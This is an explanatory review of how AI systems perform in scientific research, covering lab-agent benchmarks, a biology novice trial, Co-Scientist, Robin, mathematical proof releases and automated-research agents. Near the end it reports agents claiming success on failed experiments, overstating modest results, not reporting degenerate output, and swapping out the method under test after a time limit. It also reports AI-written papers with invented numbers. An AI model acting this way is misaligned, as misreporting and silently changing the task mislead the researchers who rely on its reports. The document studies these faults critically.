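In 2026, several teams tested how well AI agents run laboratory equipment, which is a different skill from planning an experiment. *LabOSBench* (2026) has agents operate simulated control screens for instruments such as electron microscopes. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further, using virtual instruments that replay data from real physics experiments. An agent might have to sweep a current at several temperatures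 and then work out the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting.

Ten agents, each a different combination of model and software, attempted each of 37 tasks five times. They met 70–83% of the criteria for measurement, such as setting up the sweep and collecting the data, but only 28–46% of the criteria for analysis. A language model graded the work. The best-performing agent used Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer the newest model in its line. The instruments were simulated and lacked most of the drift and other imperfections of real ones, so the measurement scores may be too high.

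Two tests used real equipment. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026), by two researchers at the instrument maker Zeiss, describes agents that controlled an X-ray microscope. In successful runs, the agent centred a plastic test object, measured it, chose the settings, took the scan and counted its internal defects. The agents moved the instrument more reliably than they found defects, because they had calibrated tools for moving it but wrote new code each time to find defects.

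Johnson and Abshire also asked whether results on their 53 benchmark tests could predict how a given configuration of the agent would do on other tests. They trained a statistical model on the results and measured how well it ranked passes above failures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.78 for new configurations on familiar tests, but 0.55 when the tests were new. A laboratory could use such a benchmark to check that an agent handles its routine work, but not to predict how well the agent will do on a new kind of experiment.

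*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent with Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing the next experiment, rather than with a person. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue dyes with water, and each method had up to 48 attempts to match the light absorption of a target mixture. The agent, which used Claude Opus 5, needed 10, 23 and 11 attempts for the three targets. Bayesian optimisation needed 21 and 34 for the first two and did not match the third.

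The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because each method had only one run per target and Bayesian optimisation had to spend its first 12 attempts on random mixtures. On two of the three targets, the agent finished before the algorithm had used any results to choose a mixture. The agent began with an even mixture and then tried each liquid alone, which a conventional program could also have done.

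### The trial with novices

None of these tests shows whether AI helps a person at a laboratory bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). For biosecurity reasons, they wanted to know whether language models could help untrained people learn skills that might also be used to make a dangerous virus.

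The trial had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, without protocols or instruction. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

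The participants had five tasks, beginning with accurate pipetting and ending with measuring RNA. The middle three, which formed the core sequence, were keeping human cells alive, assembling plasmids, and producing a virus that carried a fluorescent marker. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three.

| Outcome | Language models and internet | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
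| Core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The trial found no benefit on its main outcome, but it could easily have missed one. The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

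After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that pooled the results of all five tasks while allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the models improve it at all. The interval ranges from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, but a fivefold improvement is very unlikely. This analysis carries less weight than the planned comparison because the team devised it after seeing how few people had finished.

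Other results suggest that the language models did help, but early in the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, a larger share of the group with language models reached the step. The exception was the last step of plasmid assembly, a task in which the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. The group with language models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

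The team had picked these models partly for their high scores on protocol and virology benchmarks, so the trial suggests that such scores shouldn't be taken as a measure of practical help. The models had a document-bound role, giving advice while people did all the physical work, so the trial didn't test autonomous research. A trained biologist might have got more from the same advice by spotting its errors. The models date from mid-2025, and several generations have followed.

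### Where reliability drops

*AI for Auto-Research* concludes more broadly that AI is most capable on structured tasks that people can check from outside, and that its capability "drops sharply" on open-ended tasks that require novelty, unstated expert knowledge, long chains of reasoning or scientific judgement.

The survey opens with figures that measure output, not this drop. A system called FARS wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, and another, ARIS, raised a draft's review score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight. The evidence for the drop comes from many studies with different tasks, models and scoring, so the difference between a score for retrieving papers and a score for generating ideas would be meaningless.

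The comparison between the two kinds of step is cleaner when the same agents do both within one task, as in the physics experiments of Cai and colleagues. Agents there scored much lower on analysis than on measurement. When the researchers gave them clean data and skipped the measuring session, the share of analysis criteria that Claude Opus 4.6 met rose from 46% to 79%. Across all the agents, this closed about two thirds of the gap. Most of the apparent weakness in analysis therefore came from the long measuring session, the choices the agents made during it and any errors in the data they collected.

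The size of the drop also depends on who writes the tasks. Cai and colleagues generated 47 more tasks automatically from published papers, and the average score rose from 1.88 to 3.07 out of 4. They attribute the increase to narrower questions that needed fewer expert judgements.

The cloning benchmark provides better evidence that judgement is a weak point. In one task, the eight systems had to produce a set of DNA constructs to test how cells read a particular gene. Of the 39 sets they submitted, 38 had the first four constructs right, but none included the fifth, a control needed to rule out another explanation. Several systems had mentioned that explanation in their written answers. The claimed drop is therefore plausible, though nobody has shown that it is equally sharp across research or that it is permanent.

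### Work without an answer key

In nearly all these tests, someone other than the AI chose the question. Qin and colleagues described the dye-mixing task to the agent only as inputs and outputs, without telling it that the task involved dyes. That is a fair way to test optimisation, but it doesn't test the agent's ability to decide whether a problem is worth a day of the robot's time.

In its November update, METR tried to test such judgement with tasks graded by human opinion. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

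Novelty is difficult to score for a similar reason. In the NanoGPT test, timing the training runs could show that a change made training faster, but judging whether the idea was new took someone who knew the project's history. The Decoder reports that the project's maintainer considered about 70% of the models' ideas usable in principle, though many were not very original.

The need for an answer key also limits which questions about existing knowledge a benchmark can include. Laurent and colleagues told their question writers to make sure that no other source contradicted the answer. This rule makes grading fair, but it excludes questions on which the literature disagrees. If two good studies reached opposite conclusions about a drug for liver scarring, someone reviewing the literature would have to decide which to believe, but LitQA3 could not include that question.

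## Systems that work from documents

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical practice, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he went through the titles of papers on each subject by hand. Patients with Raynaud's tended to have viscous blood and platelets that clumped together, and fish oil reduced both. No published study had connected fish oil with Raynaud's, and Swanson had run no experiments. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* reports that medical experiments confirmed his suggestion two years later.

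Swanson's method became known as literature-based discovery. If some papers connect A (Raynaud's) to B (blood viscosity), and others connect B to C (fish oil), but none connects A to C, then a link between A and C is a hypothesis worth considering. Such links go unnoticed because researchers in separate fields seldom read one another's work. Swanson called them "undiscovered public knowledge", and *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists others he found, including one between magnesium and migraine. *EpiphaNet* presents software for this kind of search and distinguishes open from closed discovery. Open discovery starts from A and looks for an unknown C, while closed discovery starts from A and C and looks for a B that would explain the link.

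A computer can do the searching, but it finds too many links. If a disease has 100 middle terms and each connects to 100 other things, there are up to 10,000 candidates. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* tested such a search on Swanson's own examples. When its software ranked indirect links by the number of middle terms they shared, fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium came 166th for migraine. A measure from information theory ranked both even lower. The hard part is deciding which links are worth testing in an experiment, and a count of shared terms can't show whether the biology makes sense. Language models can at least read what the papers report about each link.

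### How Co-Scientist produces a hypothesis

Google's Co-Scientist both proposes links and sorts them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and its tests. *Nature* published the final paper in May 2026, and Google DeepMind opened the system to individual researchers that same month (Google DeepMind, 2026).

A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints, and can attach hundreds of papers. Co-Scientist turns this into criteria, such as novelty and whether a laboratory could test the idea. Several agents then work in parallel. In the published tests, they all ran on Gemini 2.0 models.

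The generation agent searches the web, reads papers and proposes hypotheses. It also writes imaginary debates between experts and looks for chains of assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true.

The reflection agent reviews each proposal, first discarding obviously flawed or unoriginal ideas without searching, then checking the rest against the literature. In its most thorough review, it breaks a hypothesis into assumptions, judges each one separately, and decides whether a false assumption is fatal or repairable. It also works through the proposed experiment step by step to find ways it could fail. Gottweis and colleagues call this a simulation, but the model predicts the outcome from what it has already learned, without running a simulator. The step therefore yields no new evidence, and the work still relies on documents alone.

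The ranking agent runs a tournament. It pairs up hypotheses and decides which of the two is better, after a simulated debate if both rank highly. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as chess players do, starting at 1,200. In the standard chess formula, the expected chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. The winner of a match takes points from the loser, and takes more of them if the result was unexpected.

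The evolution agent then combines, simplifies or corrects the leading hypotheses. Its versions enter the tournament as new competitors, so a bad revision can't replace a good original. Another agent groups similar ideas, and a "meta-review" agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. For example, if 90% of reviews mention that a proposed drug for a brain disease may not be able to enter the brain, the summary is meant to make the other 10% cover this too. At the end, the scientist receives a ranked list of hypotheses and an overview of the research area.

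Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's ratings of its own best hypotheses rose the longer it ran. This shows that the system gets better by its own measure, and Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth. They also asked biomedical experts to rank Co-Scientist's output on 11 goals against that of three single language models, without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist came top, with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. But ranking the four outputs at random would give an average of 2.5, so this is weak evidence that the tournament produces ideas that experts prefer, and the laboratory tests matter more.

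### A question with an unpublished answer

Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA that spread by hijacking viruses. One family has genes for a virus's head but not for the tail, which a virus needs to enter a new cell. The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, an interview with José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London, describes the puzzle of how this family had still reached many different bacteria. The answer matters to medicine because such DNA can carry genes for antibiotic resistance.

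Penadés and Costa's team had already found the answer in its own experiments but had not published it. When Google offered a trial of Co-Scientist, the team deliberately chose this question, Penadés explains in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Within two days, Co-Scientist returned five ranked explanations. The top one matched the team's finding that the elements take tails from a variety of viruses. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reports that Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his research, and Google replied that it did not.

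One strength of the design is that an answer existed but Co-Scientist couldn't look it up. However, the team had already published much of what led to the answer. Their 2023 paper described how these elements take tails from viruses, and Co-Scientist received that paper with the question. At the time, the researchers believed that an element could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked the same-cell restriction that had held the researchers back.

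Penadés agrees that the pieces were available. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he said, and he credits the system with putting them together. If he is right, Co-Scientist did roughly what Swanson did, though its question pointed more directly at the answer. That is still useful, since the team had not made the connection from the same papers. But comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the biologists' ten years is unfair to the biologists, who spent some of that time doing the experiments that established the answer and writing the paper that Co-Scientist read. The test also covered only one question, which the team knew had a good answer.

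### Drugs for liver scarring

Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes, which alter the way a cell packages and uses its DNA, contribute to liver scarring, a problem that nobody had solved. Co-Scientist proposed blocking three proteins or families of proteins involved in such changes. For comparison, Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher who co-led the study, reviewed the literature himself and chose two other targets.

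The team tested drugs against all five on organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. The signalling protein TGFβ made the organoids scar, and the cells that produced collagen, the main material of scars, glowed under the microscope.

| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Blocked scarring |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | Three inhibitors | All three blocked scarring |
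| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | One inhibitor | No benefit, and toxic to cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | One inhibitor | No benefit |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | One inhibitor | No benefit |

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's two did, but five targets are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better. If two of the five would have worked whoever picked them, both would be among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time (3 of the 10 possible pairs). Peltz may also have had worse options, because the paper describes his targets as "other" than the ones Co-Scientist had named.

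The most promising drug is vorinostat, which American regulators have already approved for treating cancer. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered it for liver fibrosis, yet they cite earlier experiments in which it reduced scarring in rodents and made the cells that cause scars less active. Co-Scientist therefore had more direct evidence to work from than Swanson did. Such evidence does not guarantee success. Peltz chose EZH2 partly because drugs that block it had reduced liver scarring in two mouse models, but the one tested here did nothing in human organoids.

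The experiment does not show whether vorinostat would help patients. The team added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, so the results show that vorinostat can prevent scars from forming, but most patients already have scars. The organoids also lack immune cells, which are important in liver disease.

### Drugs for leukaemia

For the third test, Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against 34 types of cancer. They then concentrated on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of Co-Scientist's 30 highest-ranked candidates to test on leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Three of the five, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, inhibited the cells. Pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect.

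Co-Scientist and the oncologists together had a success rate of three out of five. Nobody tested the 25 drugs that the oncologists passed over, or a set that they had picked without help, so the result doesn't show how much Co-Scientist contributed. Some of the candidates were also familiar. A clinical trial had already tested binimetinib in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, and the drug had done little for them on its own. Co-Scientist proposed giving it earlier, to patients who hadn't yet had chemotherapy.

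In a stricter version of the test, Co-Scientist had to suggest drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and it received no expert feedback. Experts chose three drugs from the top of its list, and one, KIRA6, worked. The table gives the concentration of KIRA6 that halved the growth of each cell type, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | Concentration (nanomolar) |
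|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a leukaemia cells and the TK6 control cells, which suggests that a dose could kill this leukaemia and spare healthy cells. But HL-60 and MOLM-13 are less sensitive than the control cells, so a dose strong enough to stop those leukaemias would do more harm to the control cells. KIRA6 is therefore at best a lead for some forms of the disease.

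Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations, which the team tested on two types of leukaemia cell. Five were synergistic (more effective than the drugs' separate effects would predict) in MOLM-13 cells and three in KG-1a cells, but only two were clearly synergistic in both. Even two are useful, because there are too many possible combinations for any laboratory to test them all.

### Robin and the border with in-silico research

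Co-Scientist stops after delivering its proposals, but Robin, a system from the San Francisco research laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses the results of the experiments it suggests. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

Two of Robin's agents, Crow and Falcon, search and summarise the literature. Robin used 151 papers to propose ten possible mechanisms of the disease and a way to test each in cells. A language model compared the proposals in pairs, and the top-ranked one was to improve phagocytosis, the process by which a layer of cells behind the retina clears debris. Robin then read about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs that might improve it.

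To rank 30 candidate drugs, Robin had a model judge 300 of the 435 possible pairs, chosen at random, and estimated each candidate's strength from the results. The model's top ten included about seven of the experts' top ten. The model was more consistent than the experts, though not necessarily more accurate. When shown the same pair twice, it made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts.

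People then tested the top five candidates in the laboratory. Robin had suggested using fragments of retinal cells as the debris, but they used fluorescent beads because they had these available. A laboratory compound called Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. Robin's search had found a single paper reporting this effect in human cells, so the middle term here was phagocytosis. Robin next suggested measuring which genes the compound switched on, and used the results of the first round to propose more drugs. People tested ten of these, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

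Between the rounds, the researchers uploaded the raw measurements, and a third agent, Finch, wrote and ran code to analyse them. Robin is therefore a borderline case. It draws its hypotheses from documents and relies on people for measurements, but the sorting rule classes it as an in-silico system because Finch analyses the data.

Finch's analysis of ripasudil also shows why somebody should check that step. In the 2025 preprint, Finch found that the drug increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, whereas a person analysing the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The human analysis included an extra correction for background signal, but Ghareeb and colleagues report that this signal was minimal, so the correction can't explain a fourfold difference. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, a later article in the newsletter The Batch, gives Robin's figure as 1.89-fold, much closer to the human one. Robin can run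 Finch ten times and look for a consensus, which evens out random variation but doesn't correct a mistake repeated in every run.

Ghareeb and colleagues concluded that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632, although they gave the cells ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632. They accept that a proper comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

*Nature* published the finished paper on Robin on the same day as the one on Co-Scientist. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues updated their original announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025), in May 2026. They report that the published version adds tests in cells taken directly from human tissue and another candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm. They believe nobody had proposed this mechanism for this purpose before.

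The preprint's abstract called ripasudil "a novel treatment" for dry macular degeneration, which went beyond all of this evidence. No patient with the disease had taken the drug in the study, and Nature Asia notes that Robin's candidates still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) identifies a general risk that people can mistake such systems' proposals for discoveries because the proposals are ready to test.

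### Errors in using the literature

A system that works from documents can cite a paper that doesn't exist, misreport a real one, or miss one it should have found. The laboratory tests don't measure these errors, because a drug may work in cells even if the system misread half the papers it cited to support it.

Gottweis and colleagues measured how well Co-Scientist detects that an idea is old. They gave its reflection agent a set of ideas that other researchers had already published, which should all have scored low for novelty. The agent's average novelty score was 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. A language model without access to the literature will therefore often present old ideas as new, and giving it access fixes much of the problem.

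Search helped the agent much less in telling right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the agent's score rose only from 0.643 to 0.651, where guessing would score 0.5.

Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so however well it searches, it can miss earlier work behind a paywall, and it rarely has access to negative results. Gottweis and colleagues also list invented content as a remaining weakness. They want future versions to check facts more rigorously and trace each claim to a specific figure or dataset in the source, which would let a reader catch a misreading without going through the whole paper.

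### What people still supply

In the published tests, the agents and the researchers divided the work as follows.

| Task | Co-Scientist | Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People |
| Reading papers and proposing hypotheses | Agents | Agents |
| Ranking the hypotheses | Agents | Agents |
| Choosing what to test | People, from the top of the list | People, from the top of the list |
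| Suggesting experiments | Agents | Agents |
| Doing the experiments | People | People |
| Analysing the data | People | Agents, with some human preparation and checks |

Some of the human work is easy to overlook. Experts compared pairs of Robin's hypotheses, and another model used those comparisons to write instructions for the judge. Finch depends heavily on prompts written by specialists. Robin outlines each experiment, but someone must turn the outline into a protocol precise enough to follow. A person also decides when a candidate is good enough to stop the search.

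Reading papers and proposing ideas now take little of an expert's time. In the leukaemia study, a clinician needed less than an hour to write the request, and reviewing the output took about three hours. The laboratory work is no faster than before, so validation remains the bottleneck. In Robin's experiments, the retinal cells had to fill their dishes and then grow for another seven days before anyone could add a drug. Gottweis and colleagues hope eventually to connect Co-Scientist to automated laboratories.

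## Systems that experiment on a computer

Co-Scientist and Robin needed people to run their experiments. When the experiment is code, a system can run it without help, and in mathematics it can often score the result exactly.

### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better programs by a process like natural selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main components as a language model that alters programs and an evaluator that scores them. The user normally supplies the evaluator.

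Suppose a mathematician wants to place 11 points in a square so that the two closest points are as far apart as possible. She describes the problem in words and provides a simple starting program, which might scatter the points at random. Her evaluator works out the distances between all 55 pairs of points and returns the smallest as the score. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out in its account of using the system to speed up computation on encrypted data:

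1. AlphaEvolve selects programs from its collection and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. AlphaEvolve runs the changed programs, and the evaluator scores them.
4. The highest-scoring programs that work correctly join the collection.

AlphaEvolve keeps the best programs from each round and also others that differ from them, for example in length or complexity, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that proves useful later. If it kept only the single best program, the search would soon consist of variations on one idea.

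A language model can make many bad suggestions in this cycle without doing much harm, because the evaluator rejects them. Researchers have used the method to find new mathematical constructions and to obtain new results on how hard it is to approximate the shortest route through a set of cities.

In the example, an exact score can show that an arrangement beats the previous record, but only a proof can show that no better arrangement exists. The evaluator may also fail to measure what the user wants. If the mathematician forgot to check that the points lie inside the square, AlphaEvolve would favour programs that spread them ever further apart. The search runs automatically, but people do much of the thinking when they define it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints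 and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions.

### First Proof

Many questions in mathematics require a proof rather than an object that a program can score. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten such questions from their own research. They had solved all ten but never released the answers, so no model could have found them online or in its training data. They kept the answers encrypted for a week while anyone could try the problems.

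OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten First Proof problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*, reported that the model solved five. The organisers regarded this round as an informal experiment, so that count is not a benchmark score.

*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the next round, in which the organisers themselves tested four systems on ten new problems and graded the results. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Academic teams built the other three, which are programs that call publicly available models. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, according to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). To pass, a proof had to be essentially flawless or need only minor revisions. The computing cost tens to hundreds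 of dollars per problem.

A mathematician who used only one of the four systems would have solved seven problems at most, and possibly fewer. She would also have had to work out which of its proofs were right. (Under the sorting rule, only proofs that software checks count as in-silico work.)

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unnamed internal model. Only some came with Lean proofs, so the release shows how much difference a formal check makes. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented the manuscripts as new results on open problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they form 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average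 result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

Two days after the release, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 manuscripts, or 22%, with Lean verification. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share at about 42% of the main results, citing OpenAI's repository. The two figures may describe much the same proofs, since 162 is 22% of all the manuscripts but 44% of the 372 groups of results. The higher figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had formalised more proofs in the meantime. By either count, no proof checker had confirmed the arguments behind most of the release.

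Some of those arguments soon proved wrong. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more. OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals.

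Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that can't be treated as the error rate until people have read the rest carefully, which may take a long time. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

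Even a Lean proof may not verify the argument in the paper published with it. A month before the large release, OpenAI had published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI says its model took 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen believes that the code does establish a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, Lean has not checked the argument that mathematicians would read in the paper to learn why the result is true.

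In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another famous problem. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post on the website of Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. If so, the announcement could be misleading even if the proof is flawless. Lean can't settle the dispute, because it checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement matches the official problem.

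It also cannot detect whether the ideas are new. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

The model's success rate can't be calculated by dividing 372 by 4,000, which gives 9%, because a group can contain several results and OpenAI left out those it considered less significant. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests language models on randomly sampled conjectures, so that nobody can choose problems to suit the model.

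### The AI Scientist and its reviewers

Machine-learning experiments also run entirely on a computer, but their scores are less conclusive. Although a program can measure whether a new training method reduces errors on a dataset, it can't determine whether the comparison was fair or whether the result matters.

The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI, attempts to automate the whole research process. A language model proposes ideas and searches the literature for similar work. It then writes code for an experiment, runs it, repairs the code if it crashes, and plans further experiments from the results. Finally, it plots the data, writes a paper and has a language model review it. The first version, from 2024, started from code templates that people had written. The second version needs no templates and searches a tree of possible experiments, abandoning branches that fail and extending those that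 look promising.

Sakana tested the second version by submitting three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. The reviewers did not know which papers an AI system had written. One of the three scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers beforehand. Sakana's researchers had influenced what reached the reviewers by picking three promising ideas from 40 that the system had generated, according to *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026).

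An independent evaluation of the first version, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), was much less favourable. In the evaluation, coding errors stopped 42% of the system's experiments. The system classed established techniques as new, and some of its papers contained invented numbers. Beel and colleagues compared the quality to that of a rushed undergraduate paper, though each paper cost only $6 to $15 to produce.

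*Nature* published Sakana's own paper on The AI Scientist in 2026. The main test by outsiders in that paper was the workshop acceptance. The two assessments don't contradict each other, because the system had changed between them and the workshop's reviewers saw only a selection of its work. The acceptance shows that the later version can produce a paper that reviewers will accept, but not how often the earlier faults still occur.

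Peer review is also an unreliable measure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that NeurIPS, another leading conference, twice had two committees assess the same papers independently. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. Sakana submitted three papers. If each had only a 10% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Sakana disclosed how many it had submitted, which not every developer has to do.

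### Four projects, three failures

Trehan and Chopra gave a fuller account of failed attempts. They built a simple system of six agents. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan and evaluate, and the coding tool Claude Code to run experiments and write. The agents proposed ideas by combining published papers. After AI reviews and advice from some of the papers' authors, four ideas went forward.

Three of the projects failed while the system was running or evaluating the experiments. In one project, the agent was supposed to combine a model of an environment with a method that plans ahead by searching a tree of possible actions. Training was slow, and the agent hit a time limit after 1% of the steps. It then replaced the planning method with a simpler, standard one, which removed the idea the experiment was meant to test. Another plan assumed that a system could learn from a fixed dataset, although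 it needs to collect new data as it learns. At one point the agents kept testing a hypothesis even though their baseline performed 95% below its published level, which made any comparison meaningless.

The fourth project tested whether measuring how much a language model's answers varied could reveal attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. The method didn't work well, and the paper explained why. Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted it along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. Most of the paper's four reviewers, three AI systems and one human, considered it borderline. People had checked the work and toned down its claims. At one stage the experiment had produced degenerate output, and none of the agents reported the problem until a person intervened.

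The agents also tended to report success when an experiment had plainly failed, and to describe modest results as the first of their kind. Trehan and Chopra suspect that this comes from training models to please their users. They studied four projects, too few to measure how common any of these faults are, and used models from 2025.

### The same question as the original researchers

Kirgis and colleagues used newer models and a more demanding test. They took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public, gave each question to an agent, and asked an author of the original paper to review the result. Each reviewer had spent months on the same question and could therefore judge the work in more depth than a typical conference reviewer.

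One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments, and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the software that controlled the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

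The reviewers nevertheless gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, abandoned ideas that failed these weak tests, and settled on less interesting ones. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. The other agent tried a handful of signals for detecting unfamiliar data, and when they failed, it argued that no signal from inside the model would work, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

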